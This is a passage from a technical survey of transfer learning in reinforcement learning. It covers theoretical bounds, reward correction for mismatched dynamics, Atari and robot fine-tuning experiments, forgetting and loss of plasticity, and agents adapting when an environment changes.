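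Resetting a simulator resolves the ambiguity because the programmer can put red and blue images into the same simulator and try a₁ from each. R1 and B2 then lead to different results, which rules out the wrong features. This requires a simulator that accepts states from another problem, and a physical robot can't be reset this way.

Ordinary episodes are enough under a stronger condition, which Agarwal and colleagues call reachability in the raw states. In every source, a policy that covers the features must also visit every raw state and action with some minimum probability. The agent then achieves the same regret in the target. But it needs more source data as that minimum shrinks, and the minimum is tiny when there are many possible images. Agarwal and colleagues believe the condition is generally too strong to hold in practice.

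The experiments for both settings used a "combination lock", an artificial problem in which the agent has to choose correctly at each of 25 steps to earn a reward. At each step, the target copied the dynamics of one of five sources, chosen at random. The table gives the number of target episodes needed to solve the problem, averaged over five runs.

| Method | All problems show the same images | Each source has its own images |
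|---|---|---|
| Features from the best single source | failed | failed |
| RepTransfer, ordinary episodes in the sources | 8,006 | failed |
| RepTransfer, generative access to the sources | 7,790 | 7,764 |
| True features | 7,048 | 7,336 |
| No transfer | 181,450 | 85,000 |

With generative access, transfer reduced the number of target episodes needed by a factor of about 23 in one setting and 11 in the other, and came close to the results with the true features. The first factor is imprecise because the runs without transfer had a standard deviation of 147,600 episodes. Features from one source failed because they can make two situations look the same to the learner when they behave identically in the source but differently in the target. The experiment confirms the theory in problems designed to satisfy its assumptions, but does not show how often real problems satisfy them.

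### When supervised transfer is harder

The assumptions about shared features, the span of the sources and reachability do not guarantee transfer in supervised learning. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with an example whose inputs are points in a plane. The two sources draw their inputs from discs of radius 0.5 centred on (−1, −1) and (−2, −2), and the target draws from a disc centred on (0, 1). The learner has to choose between two candidate features, which are equivalent on the source discs because both split the points along the diagonal. On the target disc, one splits the points down the middle and the other puts them all on the same side. The learner cannot tell which feature is right from any amount of source data, and the wrong choice mispredicts half of the target inputs.

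In supervised learning, a condition on outputs does not restrict inputs, so the target's inputs can come from a region that no source has explored. This cannot happen in the same way in a decision problem, because each state after the first is the result of an earlier transition. The span condition says that the sources can produce any transition that the target can, so it also restricts where the target's later states can lie. The starting state is an exception, but the method does not need features that predict it.

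Reinforcement learning is therefore not harder to transfer than supervised learning in every respect, although the comparison depends on what each learner may do. The reinforcement learner succeeds here with generative access, but it can fail with only ordinary episodes. A supervised learner that could request a label for any input could also tell the two features apart if it knew to ask about points near (0, 1), which the reinforcement learner finds by sampling transitions. The counterexample no longer applies if all tasks have the same input distribution, as the earlier supervised theory assumed.

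### Sources with different dynamics

If a source and target have similar dynamics, the simulation lemma implies that the source's best policy is a good starting point in the target. However, *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent with source data still doesn't need much less target data to find the target's best policy.

They consider a learner with a stored dataset from the source and the ability to act in the target, where only the dynamics differ. The difference is the total variation distance, half of the L1 distance in the simulation lemma. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the loss in return that we are willing to accept. For any learning algorithm there are a source and a similar target for which it needs on the order of

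H³SA / ε²

target samples. This is also what the best methods need without any source data, so transfer saves at most a constant factor.

Source data may not help even when the two problems have very similar dynamics. The theorem applies whenever the permitted difference in dynamics is at least 48ε/H², where H is the number of steps and ε is the accepted loss in return. For 20 steps, a possible return of 20 and an accepted loss of 0.01, this threshold is 0.0012, or about a tenth of a percentage point. Source data narrow the range of possible dynamics, but the choice between two nearly equal actions depends on differences smaller than that range. Similarly, knowing that a coin's chance of heads is between 49% and 51% does not reduce the number of tosses needed to tell whether it is above or below 50%.

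### Knowledge that restores the gain

Qu and colleagues show that source data can help under two assumptions. The first is that the dynamics of each state-action pair are either identical in the two problems or differ by at least a known amount β. The second is that for every state-action pair, some policy reaches it in the target with probability at least σ. Their algorithm, HySRL, first explores the target until its estimates of the dynamics are accurate to within β/4. It marks a pair as shifted if its source and target estimates differ by more than β/2. It then uses source data for the other pairs and collects further target data only for the shifted ones. If σβ is too small for the required accuracy, it ignores the source.

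With B shifted pairs, the number of target samples is on the order of

H³B/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)²

or the cost without transfer, if that is lower. The second term is the cost of finding the shifted pairs, and it does not grow as ε shrinks. Take 16 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and β = 0.4. Without transfer, the formula gives about 5.1 billion samples (ignoring constants and logarithms). If 12 of the 64 pairs have shifted, it gives about 1.2 billion. With several sources, the agent has to explore only the pairs that have shifted in all of them.

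The number of samples needed in practice can be much lower than these worst-case figures. In a grid world of this size, where the target had three states the agent could not escape, HySRL found the best policy with about a million target samples, and the comparison method without transfer converged more slowly. HySRL also kept its advantage when the programmer set β to 0.45 and the true value was between 0.05 and 0.4.

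Wu and colleagues object that differences between real environments are often gradual, and that an agent may be unable to reach every state safely. They ask for an upper limit on the difference in dynamics for each state and action instead of a lower one. Their learner computes two optimistic estimates of each Q-value, one from target data only and the other from all the data, with an allowance added for the possible difference in dynamics. Both are very likely to be at or above the true value, so the learner can safely use the smaller. If the limit is too loose to help, the first estimate is smaller and the source data have no effect.

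How much the source data save for an action depends on how much worse that action is than the best one. The reduction in regret is proportional to

N × gap × (1 − bias/gap)²

N is the number of source samples of the action, the gap is how much less return the action gives than the best action, and the bias is an allowance that grows with the permitted difference in dynamics and the length of the episode. With a bias of 0.1, the last factor is 0.64 for a gap of 0.5 and 0 for a gap of 0.1. Source data can therefore rule out clearly bad actions, but the agent needs target data to choose between actions with similar returns. This fits the lower bound of Qu and colleagues, which relies on differences too small to detect from source data.

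Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Cheung and Lyu that without prior knowledge of the bias, meaning how the source data differs from the target data, no bandit method can guarantee an improvement over learning from target data alone. A bandit is a decision problem with one step, so the same holds for decision problems in general.

Other kinds of knowledge can also help. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of target samples with known limits on how the problems differ. These could be a maximum distance between the dynamics, a maximum change in an average such as velocity, or the fact that only a few physical quantities, such as a robot's payload, differ. Suppose a push succeeds 80% of the time in the source, and the target's rate is known to be within 10 percentage points of that. If two of five pushes succeed in the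 target, the raw estimate is 40%, but the best estimate within the limit is 70%.

Awad and colleagues then choose a policy that does well under the worst dynamics near this estimate. Robust methods usually consider a set of possible dynamics centred on the source. The set has to be large enough to include the target, which makes the policies overcautious. A set centred on a better estimate can be smaller. If only a few quantities differ between source and target, the agent has fewer unknowns to learn and needs fewer samples. In tests on standard control problems, their method did better in the target than other robust and non-robust methods.

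Luo and colleagues derive similar bounds for fitted Q-iteration. One part of the error shrinks as the combined number of source and target samples grows. Another depends on the target data but not the source data, and on how large and complicated the difference between the problems is.

### Correcting the reward

One-step Bellman alignment corrects for different dynamics by weighting the source's transitions. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, change the reward instead, and let the agent practise in the source. Their source is a cheap environment such as a simulator, and it shares its states, actions, rewards and starting states with the target. The agent receives the usual reward plus

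Δr(s, a, s') = log P_target(s'|s, a) − log P_source(s'|s, a)

The formula comes from treating control as a problem of matching two distributions over trajectories. In the desired distribution, a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the target's dynamics times e raised to its total reward. The agent's distribution in the source is the product of the source's dynamics and its policy. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is the same as maximising the average in the source of

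Σ [r + log P_target(s'|s, a) − log P_source(s'|s, a) − log π(a|s)]

The last term is a bonus for randomness in the policy. The two terms before it are Δr.

A transition that is equally likely in both problems has Δr = 0. One that is common in the simulator but rare in the target carries a penalty, so the agent learns not to exploit the simulator's errors. If a corridor is open in the simulator but blocked in the target, the penalty is infinite and the agent learns to go around.

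The correction does not give the agent the target's Q-values. Suppose the payoffs are those of version 1, and going right from A leads to C with probability 0.5 in the source and 0.8 in the target, and otherwise to B. Δr is 0.47 for C and −0.92 for B, so in the source the correction lowers the reward for going right by 0.22 on average. The action's value there falls from 2 to about 1.78, although its value in the target is 2.6. On average, the correction is a penalty whenever the dynamics differ, even if the difference benefits the agent.

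The method therefore suits problems where the target's best policy also does well in the source, even if the source's best policy does badly in the target. For example, aggressive driving works on a dry racetrack and fails on ice, but careful driving works reasonably well on both. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the return of the target's best policy differs between the two problems by at most 2R√(ε/2), where R is the largest possible return, including the randomness bonus, and ε here measures the mismatch between the problems. Under this assumption, they prove that the learned policy's return in the target is at most 4R√(ε/2) below the best policy's.

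Like one-step Bellman alignment, the method also requires overlapping dynamics. The penalty handles transitions that exist only in the source, but a transition that exists only in the target never occurs during practice, so no correction can teach the agent to seek it. If going right in the source always led to B, for example, the agent would never see the reward of 3 in C.

Computing Δr doesn't require a model of the dynamics. One classifier learns to tell whether a triple (s, a, s') came from the source or the target, and a second learns to do the same from (s, a) alone. Δr is the first classifier's log-odds for the target minus the second's. The subtraction matters because a state and action may be more common in the target data only because the agent behaved differently there, not because the dynamics differ. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried weighting samples by the ratio of the dynamics,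 but this performed poorly.

The overlap condition fails if the target's states look different from the source's, as on the repainted workbench, even if the underlying problem is the same. In *Transfer RL via the Undo Maps Formalism*, Gupta, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2022) address this by looking for an "undo map" from target states to source states. Any source policy applied through the map must behave in the target as it does in the source, once the target states are translated back. If the rewards also correspond, the source's best policy applied through the map is the best policy for the target, so the agent has to learn only the map. In one test, the target was an 8 × 8 grid world rotated by 90 degrees, and the correct map rotated it back.

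## What happens when trained agents are moved to a new problem?

Researchers who train neural networks can rarely check in advance whether the source data cover the target or how far the dynamics differ. Most simply fine-tune, copying a network trained on the source and continuing to train it on the target. This usually reduces the data needed in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning it has often worked worse than training from scratch. Some later experiments have been more encouraging.

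### Atari games

Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, trained agents on ten Atari games and fine-tuned each agent on the other nine. They did this with two relatives of DQN, DQV and DDQN, using a slightly different set of games for each. All Atari games produce images of the same size, so a network from one game can process the images of another. Only the last layer, which outputs one Q-value per action, had to be replaced with a randomly initialized one.

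They measured the benefit of transfer by the area ratio:

r = (area under the fine-tuned agent's learning curve − area under the curve from scratch) / area under the curve from scratch

A ratio of 0.5 means that the fine-tuned agent earned 50% more reward over all of training than an agent that started from scratch. A negative ratio means that it earned less.

With DQV, only 28 of the 90 transfers had a positive ratio. With DDQN, 53 of 90 were within 0.1 of zero, 30 were below −0.1 and 7 were above 0.1. Transfer also depended on direction, as these DQV results show.

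| Games | First game to second | Second game to first |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing and Fishing Derby | 0.552 | −0.893 |
| Bank Heist and James Bond | 0.973 | −0.123 |
| Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man | −0.089 | −0.985 |

Part of this asymmetry comes from the target game alone. With DQV, every source helped on Fishing Derby, and none helped on Bank Heist, Enduro, Pong or Zaxxon. Similarity between games was a poor predictor of transfer, which failed in both directions between Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man even though both are maze games. The algorithm also mattered. With DDQN, the gain from Boxing to Fishing Derby shrank to 0.038, while the reverse transfer still had a ratio of −0.545.

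The ratios for Pong, some around −3, are hard to interpret. A ratio can fall below −1 only if one of the two areas is negative, which can happen because a losing Pong player scores below zero.

### Transfer from a game to itself

To find the cause, Sabatelli and Geurts built four versions of Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. One is the basic game, one has a smaller paddle, one adds random values to the picture around the paddle and ball, and one mirrors the picture so that the ball moves upwards. The actions, reward and goal are the same in all four. All 12 transfers between versions had negative ratios, although Sabatelli and Geurts had expected transfer to work between such similar games, or at least from the harder versions to the easier ones.

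The next experiment was self-transfer, in which the source and target are the same game. The agent kept its trained layers, received a new last layer and returned to that game.

| Target | Best ratio from another version | Same game, whole network fine-tuned | Same game, only the last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | −0.016 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| Small paddle | −0.026 | −0.218 | 0.141 |
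| Noisy picture | −0.121 | 0.393 | 0.674 |
| Mirrored picture | −0.248 | −0.236 | 0.059 |

Training only the last layer brought the agent back to a good policy almost immediately. Fine-tuning the whole network often ended in a worse policy than training from scratch, even though the agent had already mastered the game. The area ratio only partly reflects this. On the noisy picture it was 0.393 because the fine-tuned agent learned quickly at first, but that agent finally caught only about 80% of the balls, while an agent trained from scratch caught nearly all of them.

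Sabatelli and Geurts blame a mismatch between the trained layers, which are specialised for the source, and the random last layer. The way DQN computes its labels is a plausible mechanism. In supervised learning, a random last layer does little harm because the labels are fixed. In DQN, the last layer also helps compute the Bellman targets, which serve as its labels, so random weights make the labels wrong, and fine-tuning then adjusts the trained layers to fit them. Training only the last layer at first protects the other layers until the labels have stabilised.

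Transfer did help in a fifth version, where the agent received a reward only after catching five balls in a row. An agent trained from scratch learned nothing, probably because it almost never saw a reward. An agent first trained on the basic game could already catch balls, and it kept improving.

### More favourable results

Sabatelli and Geurts concluded that Deep-Q Networks (DQNs) transfer "barely", but other experiments with the same family of algorithms had mixed or better results. Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, ran 111 trials on three Atari games with Rainbow, an improved DQN. They copied the first two or four of the network's five layers and either froze or fine-tuned them. Transfer made little difference on Berzerk, helped on Krull and hurt on River Raid.

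The two studies disagree about freezing. When Tyo and Lipton moved four frozen layers from a good River Raid agent to a new agent for the same game, the new agent failed to learn a useful policy, even though some setting of its last layer would have reproduced the old agent's policy. Fine-tuning generally worked better than freezing in their experiments, but the result on Catch was the opposite, so neither method is a safe default.

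Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, tested transfer between more closely related problems. They used the 72 variants built into the original cartridges of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, with changes such as invisible invaders, a narrower paddle or denser traffic. They trained agents on the basic games for 200 million steps and then fine-tuned them on each variant for 10 million. In most cases the fine-tuned agent did better than both the unchanged agent and an agent trained from scratch on the variant for 10 million steps.

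All the variants use the same 18 actions, so the agents did not need a new last layer. This fits the explanation from Catch, but the studies also differ in how similar the games are and in how carefully the researchers tuned the algorithm. Rusu and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each variant and reported the best three agents. The figure of 10 million steps does not include the target experience used in that search.

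Transfer can help even when the agent's last layer is replaced with a random one. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, moved agents between Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong, and gave them a new last layer each time. They stopped training on the first game after 10 million steps because long training can reduce a network's ability to learn anything new. Over the first 20 million steps on the new game, DQN agents often did better than agents trained from scratch, while PPO agents mostly did no better or did worse.

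Halvagal and colleagues suggest that the algorithms transfer differently because they represent states differently. They found that DQN tends to represent mirror-image states similarly, whereas PPO groups states that call for the same action. All three games have mirror symmetry, but the best action in a given picture does not carry over between games. DQN's clearest failure was from Space Invaders to Pong, where the direction of the symmetry changes. The evidence is a correlation across three games with three runs each, and they have not yet tested whether giving PPO the same kind of representation would improve its transfer.

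### Skills lost before the agent needs them

In the Atari experiments, the source and target were different games. Fine-tuning can also fail when the pretrained agent already has skills that the target requires. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide the target's states into close states, which are near the start, and far states, which the agent reaches only later. Early in fine-tuning, the agent sees only the close states. Each update on these states also changes the weights that produce its behaviour in the far states, so its skill there decays before it reaches them.

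They describe two situations in which this happens. In a state coverage gap, the agent learned in pretraining only the later part of the problem and still has to learn the beginning. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent can do a little of everything, but small errors keep it from getting far. The table gives their three main tests.

| Test | Pretraining | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the best remedy |
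|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Imitation of a strong bot on 115 billion steps, for a score of about 5,000 | Score fell and did not recover | Score above 10,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, a game of 2D rooms | Only the rooms from Room 7 onwards | Success in Room 7 dropped and never fully returned | Success in Room 7 stayed close to its original level |
| Robot arm with four jobs in a row | Only the last two jobs | About the same as learning from scratch | All four jobs done in 80% of attempts |

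In the robot test, the success rate on the last job fell to zero within 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. The agent later relearned the job slowly and ended up with a different policy, so it had not simply recovered its old skill.

Two of the remedies add a penalty for moving away from the old policy π₀. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence but average it over different states:

behavioural cloning penalty = average of KL(π₀(s) ‖ π(s)) over states stored from pretraining

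kickstarting penalty = average of KL(π₀(s) ‖ π(s)) over states the current policy visits

Behavioural cloning keeps the agent close to the old policy on a fixed distribution of states, while kickstarting does so on the states the agent itself visits. Behavioural cloning worked best in the two cases with a state coverage gap, because training on stored states preserves the skills needed later while the agent learns the beginning. Kickstarting failed there because it tied the agent to the old policy in early states where that policy had learned nothing. In NetHack, the old policy was reasonable from the start, and kickstarting gave the best score. But behavioural cloning better preserved the ability to solve the game's box-pushing puzzles, which the agent meets only deep in the dungeon.

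A third remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old policy. It beat ordinary fine-tuning overall but did worse than the other remedies. Wołczyk and colleagues note that all of these methods can hold the agent back if the old policy was poor.

Fine-tuning can quickly destroy a skill that an agent has already learned. In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands to pick up, turn and place simple objects, using up to 228 years of simulated experience. When they used ordinary PPO to fine-tune the policy for inserting pegs into holes, success at the original skill fell to 0% within a few updates. They attribute the collapse to the new reward, new inputs, poor value estimates and the large policy updates that followed.

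Their procedure has three steps:

1. A new policy network, which takes the new inputs, learns to imitate the old policy.
2. The new policy acts without changing while a new value network learns to predict its returns.
3. Both networks train together, with small updates to the policy.

Lee and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time and found that the low learning rate for the policy prevented the collapse. Imitation and the separate training of the value network improved success, stability and speed.

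### Carrying over Q-values

Lee and colleagues kept the old policy but trained a new value network. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on six simulated manipulation tasks. All agents started with the same pretrained policy, but some also had a Q-function pretrained on the same stored data, and others had a randomly initialized one.

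The pretrained Q-function gave little or no advantage, and in several tasks it slowed learning. Dong and colleagues explain that this is because Q-values depend on the policy. Pretraining on the stored data estimates the values of actions under the old policy, while fine-tuning needs their values under a better one. Even when the old policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time, its Q-function ranked actions differently from the one that reinforcement learning eventually reached. Training the Q-function to favour high-value actions before fine-tuning did not close the gap.

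Wider coverage of actions helped more. Dong and colleagues trained several policies to imitate the same data, let each act in the environment, and put all their experience in the replay buffer. The policies differed slightly, so the Q-function could compare several actions in similar states. This method performed on average 1.26 times as well as ordinary Q-function pretraining.

### When the earlier problem does the damage

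Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new things. Several studies attribute its decline during long training to the changing labels of reinforcement learning. One symptom is a growing number of units that hardly respond to any input. If loss of plasticity alone explained poor transfer, the choice of source problem would matter little.

Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, found that the source task strongly affects how well an agent learns a new one. Agents controlling a simulated robot arm learned from scratch to push an object around a wall within 3 million steps, with a success rate near 100%. Agents that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole failed completely at the pushing task. Four published remedies for loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn, left success far below that of learning from scratch. But the agents then did much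 better on a third task, closing a window, which suggests that their networks could still learn.

Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 experiments on pairs of tasks. PPO suffered more from negative transfer than SAC, an off-policy algorithm, and the order of tasks mattered. With SAC, pushing tasks did little harm to later tasks but were hard to learn after other tasks. Their method gives the agent a new random network for each task, then trains a second network to imitate the successful policies for all tasks. Starting each task with a new network prevents negative transfer but also any benefit from earlier tasks, so the method suits agents that must remember many skills better than agents that must learn one new skill with little training.

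### Forgetting in language models

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised learning for fine-tuning language models and robot models on new tasks. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the models' earlier abilities significantly better. Forgetting depended on how far the model's output distribution had moved on the new task, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original model. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own outputs, whereas supervised examples may be unlike anything it would produce.

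*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that language models lose the ability to solve some problems during reinforcement learning, even when the set of training problems is fixed. Supervised training on successful answers from a reinforcement learning run caused more forgetting when the answers were in their original order than when they were shuffled, so the changing stream of data explains at least part of the loss. Replaying old successful answers reduced forgetting and matched or improved the final score.

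*Agentic-OPD* (2026) looks for the same effect in agents that use tools over several turns. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters in five domains and saved copies along the way. Throughout training, earlier copies had solved some tasks that the current copy could not, so the final model did not retain everything the agent had learned. The researchers propose using earlier copies as teachers for the tasks that the current model fails.

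### Noticing that the problem has changed

An agent can also fail to adapt because it never encounters the change. Suppose an agent has mastered version 3 of the three-state problem, where y in C gives −1, and the payoff then rises to 3, as in version 1. The agent prefers left in A and x in C, so it still receives its usual reward of 1. With ε = 0.1, it tries y only once in 400 episodes on average. The chance that it has not yet tried y is 37% after 400 episodes and 8% after 1,000. If the programmer has lowered ε to 0.01, as is common late in training, the agent tries y once in 40,000 episodes on average.

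Learning is comparatively fast after the discovery. With Q-learning and a learning rate of 0.5, two more accidental trips to C, which take about 40 episodes, raise the value of going right above 1. In the opposite direction, from version 1 to version 3, the agent loses reward almost immediately, so it notices the change without having to explore, as it must to find an improvement.

Balloch tested how much the exploration method affects adaptation, using plain PPO and ten versions of PPO with added exploration methods. Each agent first learned a source problem, and then the environment changed without warning. In four of the five problems, the agent moved through a grid towards a goal, past locked doors or lava. In the fifth, a simulated walker's thigh grew from 0.15 to 0.3 metres.

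One measure was adaptive efficiency, the number of steps the agent needed after the change to reach 95% of maximum performance. The other combined performance before and after the change:

transfer score = ½ × (final reward on the source + average reward on the target during adaptation)

The table gives adaptive efficiency in millions of steps for plain PPO and four of the methods. Lower numbers are better.

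| Change | Plain PPO | NoisyNets | RE3 | DIAYN | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2.56 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 3.65 | 7.58 |
| Harmless walls become deadly lava | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| The walker's thigh gets longer | 3.40 | 1.69 | 4.32 | 1.66 | 4.18 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

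NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, and RE3, which encourages varied experience, performed most consistently. DIAYN, which combines randomness with variety, did best on the walker. ICM rewards the agent for reaching outcomes that it predicts badly, but only if its own actions caused them. Balloch suggests that such methods may steer the agent away from changes it did not cause.

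The last row of the table is misleading. When the lava became safe, it opened a shortcut to the goal, but agents could still reach the goal by the old route. NoisyNets failed to find the shortcut, and ICM, NGU and GIRL did not find it consistently. Yet ICM has one of the best times in the table. Six of the eleven agents, including ICM and GIRL, have exactly the same time with no variation between runs, which suggests that they were counted as adapted at the first check. The transfer score is more informative here. NoisyNets scored lowest, at 0.77, and DIAYN highest, at 0.97, but plain PPO also scored 0.97.

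A separate experiment in the thesis tested Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on the model's predictions. Dreamer never found the shortcut either. A model that has learned that lava is deadly will keep predicting that it is until the agent steps on it again.

The comparison has other limits. Balloch chose the settings for the grid problems by how well agents learned a source problem. But *Is Exploration All You Need?*, an earlier report of the same research, found that in those problems the methods that learned the source fastest adapted more slowly, while the reverse held for the walker. Tuning for the source could therefore have favoured settings that are bad for adaptation. The averages also leave out runs that failed to converge, so a method that adapts quickly in half its runs and never in the rest can look better than a reliable one. Both measures only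 compare the agents with each other, so they do not show whether any learned faster than an agent starting from scratch.

The agents had trained for up to 20 million steps before the change, so loss of plasticity (a reduced ability to learn) is another possible confound. Noise in the weights may help a network keep learning as well as explore, so exploration may not be the only reason NoisyNets succeeded. All eleven agents used PPO, which transferred worse than DQN between Atari games and worse than SAC between robot tasks. The exploration methods might rank differently with another algorithm.

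Agents built on language models can make the same mistake without any change to their weights. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows agents that play unfamiliar games by writing programs and keeping notes. In one game, the action that brings two markers together in level 4 moves them apart in level 5 and together again in level 6. All three runs with Anthropic's Opus 5 wrongly carried the level 4 direction into level 5. Two of them then rewrote their programs to treat the direction as unknown, and in level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. The third run only corrected the stored direction and failed again when it used that correction in level 6.
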